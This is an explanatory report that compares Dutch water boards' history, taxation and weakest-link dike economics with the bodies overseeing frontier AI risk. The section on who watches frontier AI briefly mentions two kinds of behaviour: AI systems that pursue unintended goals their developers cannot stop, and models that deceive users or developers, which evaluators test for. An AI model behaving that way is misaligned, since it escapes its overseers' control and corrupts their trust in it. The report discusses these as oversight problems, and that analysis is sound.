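# What Dutch water boards can teach institutions that oversee frontier AI risk

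## What a water board is, and who oversees frontier AI

A water board (in Dutch, *waterschap*) is a regional public authority in the Netherlands whose only task is water management. The country has 21 of them. They maintain dikes, control water levels in ditches and canals, protect water quality and treat sewage, and they fund nearly all of this with their own taxes. The oldest one still operating dates from 1255.

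Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, the developers, train these models and mostly sell access to them. Over the past few years, governments, private testers and the developers have been setting up ways to keep these models from causing a disaster.

Water boards have dealt for more than seven centuries with a danger that seldom strikes but can reach everyone behind a dike through one badly maintained stretch. That makes them worth studying for anyone designing AI oversight. However, AI developers build and sell the hazard themselves, whereas water is a natural hazard that nobody profits from making worse, and this large difference affects every comparison between the two.

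No published study seems to have compared water boards with the oversight of AI. The Dutch history is sourced, but the lessons for AI are this report's inferences unless a named author drew them.

### Why the Netherlands needs dikes

A polder is an area enclosed by flood defences, where people control the water level. Rain and seepage cannot drain out on their own, so pumps lift the surplus into a higher system of canals and lakes that carries it to a river or the sea. A dike is an embankment that keeps outside water out.

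That water comes from the sea and the rivers. In a storm surge, wind drives the sea up against the coast. In a river flood, heavy rain and meltwater upstream swell the Rhine or the Meuse until the river fills its flood plain and presses on the dikes. Ice used to make river floods worse. Floes jammed between the banks and dammed the river, and the water behind them went over or through the dike.

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies at or below mean sea level. More than half would flood without dunes and dikes, according to *Water besturen* (Dekking, Elfferich-Rodenburg and colleagues, 2023), the water boards' own handbook. More than ten million people live in the area that would flood, which produces about 80 percent of the country's national income. Four of the handbook's five writers work for the Union of Water Boards, the boards' association, so it is more reliable on law and figures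 than on how well the boards perform.

People created much of this low ground themselves. *Water management in the Netherlands*, a 2019 booklet from the national water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, and the boards' association, explains that medieval villagers dug ditches to drain peat marshes for farming. Peat oxidises and settles as it dries, so the fields gradually sank below the streams beside them, and the villagers needed dikes and pumping mills to keep the land they had drained. Stronger pumps have kept the land sinking ever since, while the sea has continued to rise.

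### Who does what with Dutch water

Blankesteijn and Pot (2024), in *Water Governance in the Netherlands*, describe the system as multilevel, publicly financed and, next to many other countries, still relatively decentralized. Five kinds of authority share the work:

- The national government makes water policy. It also sets the safety norms for the primary flood defences, the dunes and dikes that hold back the sea and the large rivers, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Water management in The Netherlands* explains.
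- Rijkswaterstaat, the executive agency of the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management, runs the main system: the coast, the large rivers, the IJsselmeer lake, some canals and the dams across the sea inlets. It warns other authorities when high water or a storm is on its way.
- The 12 provinces set up and abolish water boards, give them their tasks and supervise them.
- The 21 water boards manage regional waters and most of the dikes, and they treat waste water.
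- The municipalities run the sewers and look after groundwater in towns.

The water boards have a low profile, but they manage about 3,200 kilometres of primary flood defences and another 14,900 kilometres of lesser ones, compared with Rijkswaterstaat's 245 kilometres. They also manage 240,000 kilometres of watercourses and some 6,150 pumping stations, and employ about 12,000 people.

Lawyers call this functional government, meaning a public authority with one limited task, unlike a municipality, province or state, which has general powers. A water board cannot decide to take on something new, as a municipality can with a theatre or a youth programme, because its task is fixed in advance. Having a fixed task also protects the board. IPLO, the Dutch government's information point for environmental law, explains that each province assigns the boards their tasks by regulation, and that the law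 makes the boards the default choice unless this would harm the good organisation of water management. A province that wanted to manage the dikes itself would need the minister's approval, and Dekking and colleagues have no doubt that the minister would refuse.

A water board's territory is a drainage area or a dike ring (land inside one closed line of flood defences), so it rarely matches a province or a town. The Rivierenland board covers parts of four provinces, and Amsterdam is divided among three boards.

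A general board of 18 to 30 members heads each water board, a range that the Waterschapsblad (2026), the boards' official gazette, still gives. Residents elect all but four members. Interest groups appoint the other four to reserved seats, two for owners of farmland and other undeveloped land and two for managers of nature reserves. The general board adopts the budget, taxes and bye-laws, and it chooses an executive board from its own members to do the daily work.

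The Crown appoints the chair, called the *dijkgraaf* (literally "dike count") in many boards, for six years after the general board makes a recommendation. The chair votes in the executive board but not in the general board. If danger threatens and neither board can be convened, the chair may take any measure that those boards could have taken, but must answer to the general board for it afterwards.

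Water boards differ most from other Dutch local authorities in how they are funded. Provinces and municipalities rely largely on grants from the national government. The boards raised €3.5 billion in taxes of their own in 2023, nearly all from a water system levy (€1,848 million) and a sewage treatment levy (€1,609 million). They may spend this money only on their own tasks, so dikes do not have to compete with schools and hospitals in another government's annual budget. The only substantial state contribution is for strengthening primary flood defences, for which the boards and the state each paid €213 million in 2022, half of the total.

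The boards also make and enforce rules. Their bye-laws forbid anyone to build, dig or plant on or near a dike or other waterwork without a permit. A board can put a violation right itself (administrative coercion), impose a penalty payment, issue a fine for lighter offences or draw up a criminal report. The Dutch Criminal Code also makes it a crime to damage such works on purpose (Havekes, Koster and colleagues, 2017, *Water Governance*).

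Water boards write rules, enforce them and tax people to pay for it, so they need oversight. The province can suspend or annul a board's decision, but under Article 133 of the Constitution only where the decision conflicts with the law or the public interest, and it hardly ever does. The province can also give a board instructions, and so can the minister where supraregional interests or international obligations require it. Citizens can challenge a permit or a tax bill before an administrative court. About a hundred a year complain to the National Ombudsman, often because a board refused to waive their taxes.

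Most of this structure is younger than the boards' medieval image. The main dates come from Havekes and van Dam (2022), in *Dutch Regional Water Authorities*, from Rijkswaterstaat and from Dekking and colleagues:

- 1255: Rijnland, the oldest board that still exists, takes shape around Leiden.
- 1798: A national water office opens, the forerunner of today's Rijkswaterstaat.
- 1841: The boards lose their own courts and gain powers of direct enforcement in return.
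- 1848: A new constitution provides for a general law on water boards, but nothing comes of it.
- 1953: A storm surge floods the south-west and kills 1,836 people.
- 1970: Parliament passes a law on water pollution, and most of the work passes to the boards.
- 1992: The Water Boards Act, the general law first planned in 1848, comes into force.
- 2023: A new law cuts the reserved seats to four per board.

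### Who watches frontier AI

The worst harms people fear from frontier AI fall roughly into two groups, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means a model helps someone do great damage, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers. Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, mentions researchers who worry about biological and nuclear weapons and about human extinction. It also covers more ordinary harms such as lost jobs, biased decisions and disinformation.

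No single authority has the job of preventing this. In December 2026 the work is spread over several kinds of body:

- Developers write safety policies for themselves. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes dangerous abilities that the company tests its models for and the safeguards that should follow.
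- Independent evaluators test models or review a developer's safety claims from outside. METR measures how much models can do on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their users or developers.
- Government institutes run tests for the state. Britain has the AI Security Institute. In the United States the task went in 2025 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards agency.
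- Laws put duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable ones, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a law with similar aims, the RAISE Act.

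A water board writes the rules for a dike, inspects it, collects the money to repair it and can step in when someone damages it. In AI, these powers are split among different bodies, where they exist at all. A private evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show, and none of the listed bodies funds itself through its own tax.

### How an analogy helps, and how it misleads

People who argue about AI oversight often cite precedents. Vermeer observes that people already use answers to the question "What is artificial intelligence (AI) like?" to justify particular ways of governing it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Supporters of open models ask for the openness that shaped the internet, and others want a moratorium like the one geneticists once observed. Each precedent implies its own remedy, so the choice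 of precedent does much to decide the argument.

Vermeer's way round this is to ask which properties of a technology made its governance work or fail, and then whether AI has them. He compares four cases:

| Property | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Civilian and military uses | yes | yes | yes | no (as of the 1970s) |
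| High barriers to taking part | yes | falling over time | no | no |
| Physical things to control | yes | yes | no | yes |

Nuclear controls are a useful but imperfect model for overseeing AI. Fewer states acquired the bomb than American leaders feared in the 1960s, and Vermeer stresses that the controls focused on things inspectors can find, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Knowledge was much harder to control. The United States tried to keep a monopoly on it, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The final product of AI development is a set of digital files, which a thief or an insider can copy. An AI agency modelled on the nuclear one would need something physical to count, and states would have to agree on the danger. In 2024 Vermeer found scenarios of AI catastrophe much less concrete than those of nuclear war.

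He uses encryption as a cautionary example. From the late 1970s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users got it anyway, American software firms probably lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. Standards bodies that worked in the open governed the internet more successfully, but its founders faced no obvious threat to human life when they began.

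The geneticists' moratorium held. In the early 1970s scientists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community and a narrow, technical question. By 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, created in violation of his country's rules, the field was larger, the commercial stakes were higher and the dispute was partly about ethics. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development had even less success, and many of its signatories ignored it.

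Vermeer's choice of model depends on how AI develops. If AI turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear regime fit. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, the governance of genetic engineering is the better guide. If it poses little risk, the internet model fits.

Comparing his list of properties with water management shows that it omits whether the danger existed before the people who manage it. He had no need to ask, because all four of his cases are technologies that somebody chose to develop. Flood defence also fits the last property on his list almost too well, because a dike is a physical object in a known place that nobody can copy or leak.

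### The transfer test

People who start by admiring water boards will find resemblances to frontier AI oversight. The other precedents invite the same mistake, but water boards may invite it more because they have lasted so long. The transfer test guards against this by identifying, for one feature of the boards at a time, the condition that made it work and checking whether that condition also holds for frontier AI. If it does, there is a case for copying the feature. Otherwise, the feature may still be useful, but something else has to do what the condition did in the Netherlands.

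A Dutch water board's territory follows the water and ignores provincial borders. This works because engineers can map the area that a breach would flood, and the people inside it are the ones with a reason to pay for protection. The risks of frontier AI mostly can't be mapped this way. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in a hundred others, and a pathogen designed with its help would not stop at national borders. The data centres that train the largest models do stand in particular places under particular governments, so an overseer has somewhere to inspect, but their locations don't show who is at risk.

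The difference in who profits is also less clear-cut than it first looks, because Dutch landowners gained from work that increased the danger of flooding. Draining the peat sank the land, and Havekes and van Dam point out that reclaiming land from the sea narrowed the inlets, which raised the water in them. Still, the extra danger was a slow side effect of farming, and even an owner who lived in a distant city had property behind the same dike as his neighbours.

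A developer's position is different because it earns more by making its models more capable, and greater capability is also much of what makes them dangerous. Developers would also suffer in a worldwide catastrophe, which gives them some reason for care, but each keeps all of its own profit and bears only a small part of the harm. The nearest Dutch parallel is probably the factory that discharged its waste into a board's canals.

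## Why a shared dike needs common rules

Landowners behind the same dike all lose when it breaks, but that common interest was not enough to keep medieval Dutch dikes in repair. The early water boards did little except supervise the owners who had to maintain the dikes and penalise those who neglected them.

### The lowest stretch decides

A dike protects everyone behind it only as well as its lowest stretch does. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good, because the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the idea in a 1983 article that begins with a story, retold in the economics blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012). On Anarchia, a round island prone to flooding, each inhabitant owns a piece of land and decides how high a dike to build there. If one of them builds low, the whole island floods.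 When the n owners build to heights x₁ to xₙ, everyone's protection is X = min(x₁, …, xₙ).

Many shared goods, unlike a dike, do not depend on their weakest part. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with city walls. If a city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' total labour, X = x₁ + … + xₙ, a citizen who stays at home weakens it only a little. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, protection is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection is a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), and one great effort is enough.

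The temptation to free ride, or benefit from a shared good without contributing to it, depends on which of these rules applies. In Varian's model, when efforts add up or only the best one counts, one person does all the work, usually the one whose benefit is largest relative to the burden of the work. On Anarchia a free rider floods his own fields, so Hirshleifer expected the islanders to build high dikes without anyone forcing them.

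The formula is a little too strict for real dikes. A stretch that is slightly too low may hold in most storms, and a breach may flood only the nearest fields. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) allows for intermediate cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smallest the most weight. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) call such goods "weaker-link" and mention dike building as an example.

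### Four landholders on one dike

In this invented example, four landholders each own a quarter of the dike round a polder. Each metre of height costs a landholder 10 guilders a year. Floods cost each of them an average of 60 guilders a year if the lowest stretch is one metre high, 30 if it is two metres and 15 if it is three. The table shows one landholder's total yearly cost, including the dike and flood losses.

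| Own dike | Lowest neighbour at 1 m | Lowest neighbour at 2 m | Lowest neighbour at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 m | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 m | 90 | 60 | 45 |

In every column the cheapest choice is to match the lowest neighbour. If everyone builds to three metres, each landholder bears 45 guilders and nobody gains by cutting back. If all four dikes stand at one metre, each bears 70, but anyone who raises only his own stretch adds to his costs. Game theorists call both outcomes Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only his own dike, so low dikes are as stable as high ones.

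The outcome depends on how much the landholders trust each other. Going from one metre to two costs a landholder 10 guilders and saves 30 only if all three neighbours do the same, so it pays when the chance of that is better than one in three. If the neighbours decide independently, each must be at least about 69 percent likely to build to two metres. With ten landholders, each of the others must be about 89 percent likely to do so, and with a hundred, about 99 percent.

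*Flooding and the weak link game* argues that Hirshleifer was too optimistic, because people in many experiments usually ended up at a worse outcome than he expected. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, got results that fit the theory much better, with the least free riding in the weakest-link version. Their players moved one after another, which probably explains much of the difference. Varian shows that when the second player can see what the first has done, only the best of the stable outcomes remains, because the first player knows that the second will match him. Varian also finds that when people's costs differ, the system becomes less reliable as more people share it, because the person with the highest costs sets the level of effort for everyone.

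Anarchia is a flawed example because, as Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, nothing stops an owner from building a dike around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. In Brooks's example of a square island with one owner in each half, a shared dike along the shore is four side lengths long. If the first owner rings his own half, he needs three lengths, and the second needs two more along his own shore, so together they build five. People therefore share a dike partly because it is cheaper, but separate rings can be the better choice where neighbours want very different levels of protection.

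The Dutch had inner dikes too, and quarrelled over them. One night in 1751, men from Appeltern and three neighbouring villages fought over a local cross dike, and one man died (Milja van Tielhof, *Discussies over zes eeuwen waterbeheer en samenleving*, 2023).

Now suppose only two of the four landholders own any dike. The other two farm inland and lose just as much in a flood. Each coastal owner has twice the length of dike to maintain, so a metre of height costs him 20 guilders a year.

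| Arrangement | Each coastal owner | Each inland owner | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m, coastal owners pay | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| 3 m, coastal owners pay | 75 | 15 | 180 |
| 3 m, all four pay equally | 45 | 45 | 180 |

The coastal owners stop at two metres, although the four owners together would be better off at three. A third metre costs 40 guilders and saves 60, but half of the saving goes to the inland owners, who pay nothing. Splitting the cost of the whole dike equally would give the coastal owners reason to build the third metre, but it would raise each inland owner's total cost from 30 guilders to 45, so the inland owners would have good reason to object. If each inland owner instead paid between 5 and 15 guilders towards the third metre, all four would be better off than at two metres.

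### Dike duty in kind

The medieval rules governed dike duty in kind, under which each landholder or village maintained an assigned stretch of dike with its own labour and materials. Tim Soens (2023) notes in *De teloorgang van het poldermodel*, a review of van Tielhof's book on six centuries of water management, that the same arrangements appear in regions from Flanders to Friesland from the thirteenth century onward.

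The first step was to divide the dike's upkeep by land area. A farmer with twenty morgen (a morgen was a little under a hectare) looked after twice as much dike as a farmer with ten. Nobody was exempt, and Soens lists the smallest crofter, the bishop of Utrecht and the German emperor among those who owed a share. Numbered posts marked each person's stretch, and an artist drew them on the Waal dike near Ochten as late as 1789.

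The dijkgraaf and the *heemraden*, the members of the board, then inspected the dike in a round called the *schouw*. They judged each stretch in a ritual exchange of questions and answers, and the round was a court session as well as a survey.

If an owner had neglected his stretch of the dike, inspectors could stay on the spot, eating and drinking at his expense until he repaired it, a practice the Dutch called *teerschouw*. The penalty began at once and grew with every day of delay, which pushed him to finish the repair before the next storm. He could not escape it by moving away, because his land stayed where it was.

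Landowners also cared who inspected the dikes. Van Tielhof found protests against officials from elsewhere, including one man whom protesters considered unfit to be dijkgraaf because he owned no land in the district. An inspector who owned land behind the dike had his own reason to inspect it carefully.

Such rules would set the height to which the four landholders in the example must build and give each of them reason to expect the others to comply. Varian argues similarly that a weakest-link good has many stable outcomes, and that a legal standard of due care gives everyone the best one to aim at. He adds that the penalty has to depend on fault. If landholders were fully compensated for a neighbour's negligence however little they had done themselves, they would have no reason to maintain their own stretches.

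### Pooling

Dike duty in kind suits places where the people who maintain the dike are also the people who need it. In much of the Netherlands, this changed as the land behind the coast sank. A dike that had once protected a small farming community came to protect a whole region, most of whose landowners had never contributed to its upkeep.

Pooling (*gemeenmaking*) replaced landowners' duty in kind with a common tax, which officials of the water board or local government used to hire labourers and contractors. The tax often also covered land that had previously benefited from the dike without contributing. Van Tielhof sees pooling as perhaps the greatest change in the six centuries she studied. Many Flemish sea dikes were pooled by the fifteenth century, while some regions kept the old duties into the nineteenth.

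Inland owners resisted because they remembered, or claimed to remember, a time when the dike did nothing for them. Some coastal owners also liked the old system. At Putten in 1611, landowners argued that their forefathers had measured out the dikes among themselves and that it should stay that way.

Agreement seldom came without outside pressure. At Bunschoten on the Zuiderzee, every big step towards widening the group of payers followed arbitration, by an abbot in 1301, the bishop of Utrecht in 1409, a marshal in 1467 and a committee of the provincial States in 1603. According to Soens's summary of van Tielhof, widening the group also required a developed rural economy and a hinterland large enough to contribute substantially. The last opponents often gave way after a flood.

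Rulers in the German principalities along the North Sea often forced pooling on landowners and later had to undo it. Dutch authorities, who lacked that power, supplied ideas and subsidies and made the quarrelling parties negotiate. Landowners who had agreed to pooling rarely went back on it. But under the Dutch Republic, many disputes went unresolved for a long time because nobody could impose a settlement.

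### Groningen, 1717

On Christmas Day 1717 a storm surge killed more than 10,000 people around the North Sea, according to *Resilient societies, vulnerable people*, a study of floods before 1800. More than 2,000 of them died in the province of Groningen. Van Tielhof mainly blames the outdated rules for the sea dikes there. Farmers in the coastal villages still had to maintain the dikes in kind, even though the dikes by then protected a large part of the province.

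Soens attributes the floods of 1686 and 1717 to Groningen landowners, who from the seventeenth century enclosed the salt marshes that had weakened storm surges before they reached the sea dikes. Van Tielhof answers that before those floods people had built only low summer dikes on the marshes, and that full enclosure came later. If her dates are right, Soens's explanation is much weaker. Her own explanation would still be unproven, but it fits the worked example, in which coastal owners who pay alone stop building too soon.

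The two historians disagree more broadly about whom pooling served. Soens accepts that pooled maintenance suited specialised commercial farming, but he objects to treating it as a natural improvement because he thinks it mostly followed shifts in power. In coastal Flanders the change to money payments came around 1270 to 1280, as townspeople bought land and let it on short leases. Owners who lived in town would not do the dike work themselves. The reform suited large landowners, while ordinary farmers gradually lost both their dike work and their say in the boards.

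Van Tielhof accepts that some cases support him. When the IJssel dike near Doesburg was due to be pooled at the end of the seventeenth century, town landowners got their way over the farmers. But she found no general pattern of this kind, and thinks many commercial farmers also wanted pooling so that they could specialise. Both historians can be largely right, since pooling can make a dike safer and also give control to the people who pay the most.

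The same arrangement existed in France. In 1543 the landowners of the northern Camargue, in the Rhône delta near Arles, formed an association that still exists. Its members paid dues according to the amount and quality of their land (Morera 2023, *Water, Politics, and Society*). Nobles, clergy and townsmen met on an equal footing as owners, but tenant farmers had no say. Morera also describes a voluntary pact that craftsmen and other residents signed in 1673 to look after the Bièvre, a small and filthy river in Paris. The pact did not last many years. The river improved after the monarchy clarified who had authority over it, and a royal decree followed in 1732.

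### Which AI risks have a weakest link

Developers that test their own models are in much the same position as landholders who each maintain their own stretch of a dike. Each company decides how carefully to work, and a failure at one of them can hurt people who have never used its products. Whether this makes safety a weakest-link good, where the least careful developer determines how well everyone is protected, depends on the harm.

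Misuse comes closest to being a weakest-link good. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, however well guarded the others are. The weakest link is therefore the worst-guarded model among those capable enough to help. Loss of control is probably a weaker-link good, since one runaway system could do damage everywhere but good defences elsewhere might contain it.

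Other parts of AI safety work differently from a shared dike. A reliable method for making models honest would be a best-shot good, because if one team found and published it, the others could copy it. Knowledge about accidents grows with each report. A biased hiring tool mainly harms the people it judges, so the dike comparison does not apply.

Where there is a weakest link, the transfer test depends on whether the conditions that made dike duty in kind work also hold for frontier AI. The most important condition is that a landholder with a lower dike than his neighbours gained little beyond the labour he saved. A developer that skips a month of testing, however, can release its model a month earlier and take customers from its rivals. A similar reward changes the outcome of the polder example. Suppose that any landholder whose dike is lower than all the others' earns an extra 25 guilders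 a year. With everyone at three metres, each bears a cost of 45 guilders, but the first to drop to two metres bears only 25. Once everyone is at two metres, the same reward makes it worth dropping to one. The only stable outcome is that everyone has a one-metre dike and bears a cost of 70 guilders.

In the original polder, an inspector mainly reassures people, because a landholder who trusts the others to build high wants to do the same. When the prize is added, the inspector has to catch cheats, and the penalty has to outweigh the prize. An AI overseer would need penalties that take effect before a disaster, as those of the *teerschouw* did, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, however high the damages were set.

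Another difference is that anyone could walk along a dike and see a low spot, but a model's dangerous abilities show up only under testing, and developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. This makes it harder for developers to follow one another's good example, which seems to have helped the players who moved in turn.

A polder also had a known shoreline and a known list of owners, whereas a new AI developer with enough money and chips can start anywhere. If Varian is right about groups whose costs differ, each newcomer adds to the risk that some developer will find precautions too expensive. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so there is no list of the people who could remove the safeguards.

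In AI, the closest equivalent to a shoreline is computing power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) repeats an argument from earlier research that computing power is the easiest part of AI to govern, because chips can be detected and counted and come from a very concentrated industry. An overseer that tracked the largest computing clusters could at least list the companies able to train the most capable models, though not everyone who later obtains a copy.

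The inner dike has only a partial counterpart in AI risk. A bank can strengthen its own computers against AI-assisted attacks, whatever AI developers do. A country would find it much harder to seal itself off from a new pathogen.

### Developers who want a common rule

Employees of AI companies have begun to describe the problem in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request suggests that they do not think one careful company could solve the problem alone.

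Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that September, and the heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, backed him. In November, he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Later that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on capability.

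The plan mostly resembles a dike inspection round. Evaluators would live inside the company, as medieval inspectors lodged with a defaulter, but they would arrive before anything went wrong. The waiting period would work like a prescribed dike height and reduce the reward for being first. Each developer would still do its own safety work rather than pool it with others.

These statements are good evidence that developers see a collective-action problem, in which each would prefer general restraint but loses by acting alone. They are weaker evidence that developers would accept a strict rule, because developers risk very little by calling for one. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were seeking rules for their own benefit. The large landowners Soens describes would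 probably have recognised the charge. They pushed for pooling, which suited them and may well have improved the dikes. Anthropic would find the rules easier to meet than a small competitor would. That is a reason to examine closely how the rules would treat small developers, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

### Whether AI safety is a commons

Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel-winning political economist, studied communities that had looked after shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without private owners or state control. She found that the ones that lasted tended to share eight features: clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, a say for those affected, monitoring, penalties that rise with the offence, cheap ways to settle disputes, a recognised right to organise and, in large systems, several nested layers of organisation. Medieval water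 boards had most of these features, which might suggest running AI as a commons too.

Garrido-Merchán's paper is the most systematic attempt to apply Ostrom to AI. He divides AI into five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and rates how far existing institutions in each layer meet Ostrom's eight principles. These institutions include data cooperatives, public computing programmes and the openly built language model BLOOM. He describes his ratings as a map, not a measurement.

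Safety from catastrophe is not one of the five layers, and it would be hard to add because Ostrom's theory deals mainly with resources that people can use up, such as irrigation water. Van Tielhof explains that commons theory fits Dutch dikes badly for this reason. A dike protects a thousand people as well as it protects ten, and the threat to it is people who benefit without contributing. Protection from an AI disaster is the same, because one country's safety takes nothing from another's. The theory suits computing power and electricity better, because they can be used up. Morera also cautions that Ostrom's ideas grew out of places where the state had failed and cannot simply be applied to old Europe, with its strong legal culture.

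The knowledge and evaluation layer comes closest to safety, since it includes the benchmarks people use to measure models. Garrido-Merchán finds free riding there, with rich companies using shared tests and software the most and contributing the least to their upkeep. The tests also lose their value as models train on the answers.

Penalties that rise with the offence are the least developed of the eight principles across his layers. An AI commons can usually do little to a member that breaks the rules except exclude it. Exclusion would be nearly useless for frontier AI, because a developer outside the group could keep training. The *teerschouw* is a model for a penalty short of exclusion. An overseer could station evaluators at a developer that fails an inspection, charge it for their stay and hold back its next release until it fixes the fault. The overseer would need legal power over the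 release, as the medieval board had power over landowners, who could not move their land.

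## How the protected paid for their dikes

Once landowners paid money instead of labour, each water board had to decide how much each landowner owed. The boards followed the benefit principle (in Dutch, *profijtbeginsel*), under which whoever gains more from the work pays a larger share of the cost. An old Dutch saying expresses the same idea more bluntly, that whoever the water harms must keep it out. The boards collected the money as an earmarked tax, which the law reserves for one purpose.

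Having the people behind a dike pay for it worked well while a board protected farmers who all owned land in the same polder. It worked less well where a polder could not afford its own dike, or where towns and factories grew up behind dikes that farmers paid for.

### Polders too poor for their dikes

A small polder needs more dike per hectare than a large one. A square polder one kilometre across and surrounded by water contains 100 hectares and needs four kilometres of dike, or 40 metres per taxable hectare. A square polder four kilometres across contains 1,600 hectares and needs 16 kilometres of dike, or 10 metres per hectare. The Netherlands had more than 2,600 water boards around 1950, and many of them raised too little tax to maintain their works.

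In Zeeland, the island province in the south-west, a polder was called "calamitous" if its land yielded too little to pay for its dikes. Just before the 1953 flood, the province had 20 water boards responsible for the dikes of such polders. As in Groningen, the polders on the waterfront often maintained the sea dike for those further inland.

When a waterfront polder ran out of money, it asked the province, and later the state, for a tax exemption or a subsidy. In a few cases the province or the state took over the dike. Elsewhere the authorities made the inland polders contribute, merged polders, or set up a regional board that could tax everyone the dike protected.

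### Old burdens in the price of land

Inland owners resisted equal rates, arguing most persuasively that buyers of land with a low dike tax had already paid for the low tax, because such land sold for more than similar land with a high one. If two fields of equal quality were taxed at 2 and 10 guilders a year, and investors expected a return of 4 percent, a buyer would pay about 200 guilders more for the first field, because 200 guilders would earn 8 guilders a year elsewhere. If the board then charged both fields 6 guilders, the first owner would lose 4 guilders a year, or about 100 guilders of the field's value, and the second would gain as much, though neither had done anything to deserve the change.

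This complaint is fair from someone who bought recently, but weaker from a family that has owned its field for generations. Almost any change in a land tax raises some prices and lowers others, so a rule against that would have kept the medieval shares in place for ever. The low tax also lasted only as long as the waterfront polder kept paying for a dike it could no longer afford.

Farmers also expected a larger board to use less of their own labour and more paid staff, and so to charge more. They feared that officials would push them aside. Some board members simply liked the standing the post gave them.

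### Taxes higher than rents

By 1960 landowners often owed their water board 30 to 50 percent of their land's annual rental value. In a few cases the tax exceeded 100 percent, so owners who let their land lost money on it. The percentages were so high partly because the government held rents down. But flood protection was also becoming more expensive, as were the roads that many boards maintained, which had to carry more and more traffic.

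Buildings were an obvious source of more money, but many boards taxed them lightly or not at all. In Zuid-Holland, the province around Rotterdam and The Hague, new boards for whole islands charged the owners of buildings but deliberately kept rates low in built-up areas. Votes were allocated according to payment, so building owners would have gained a majority if they had contributed more than half of the money. In effect, farmers paid more to keep control of the boards.

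Noord-Brabant, the next province to the south, tried another way. In 1953 it got a separate board, the Brabantse Bandijk, for the main flood defences in its western part. The board charged the municipalities, so every inhabitant contributed through the local budget. The High Court ruled the charge illegal in 1963, because only an act of Parliament could force a municipality to spend money.

Parliament took almost thirty years to act. In 1974 a commission proposed that boards should represent and charge the owners of houses, and assumed that tenants had the same interests as their landlords. A few years later, the responsible minister replied that inhabitants should also be represented and pay. According to Havekes and van Dam, the boards' power to tax eventually extended to the whole population, including farmers, residents, owners of houses and industrial buildings, and nature reserves.

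### Bargaining over the Delta Works

The flood of 1953 raised the question of whether the people living behind the dikes should still be responsible for them. A senator named Louwes argued that, under the old saying, flood protection was now a national responsibility because the disaster had struck the whole population. The government paid to restore the broken dikes to their former condition, but not to improve them.

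It also planned the Delta Works, a series of dams across the sea inlets of the south-west, and stronger dikes along the rest of the coast. Under the Delta Act of 1958 the state built and paid for the dams. The boards behind them no longer had to raise their own dikes, so the government wanted to charge them.

Under a bill of April 1963, a board that strengthened its own dikes would get a subsidy of 75 percent of the cost, and a board that a dam had relieved of this work would pay the state 25 percent of what it had saved. If the work would have cost 10 million guilders, either board would pay 2.5 million, regardless of where engineers built the dams. A board would pay less if the cost exceeded a set share of the rental value of the property in its district. The government based these terms on the benefit principle and on financial capacity, meaning that people should pay according to what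 they gain and what they can afford.

Parliament and the boards thought even a 25 percent contribution was too high. They demanded 95 percent subsidies and 5 percent contributions, because the whole country had an interest in flood protection and the boards could not tax many of those who benefited locally. In 1968 the cabinet gave in, raising the subsidies to 100 percent and cancelling the contributions. The cabinet still held that the protected land gained most, but few boards could pay, and charging nothing was easier to administer.

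In 1963 the boards' association proposed that the state cover 30 percent of their whole budget, because their work benefited far more people than paid for it. The association saw no need for extra state influence in return, since the provinces already supervised the boards and the boards were thrifty.

A working group of several ministries rejected the idea in 1967. It argued that public bodies often benefit outsiders and that this does not justify general support. The group wanted the boards to give up the tasks that did not mainly serve the people who paid, namely roads, recreational facilities and the coastal defences. It thought the coastal defences worked as one system and belonged to the state.

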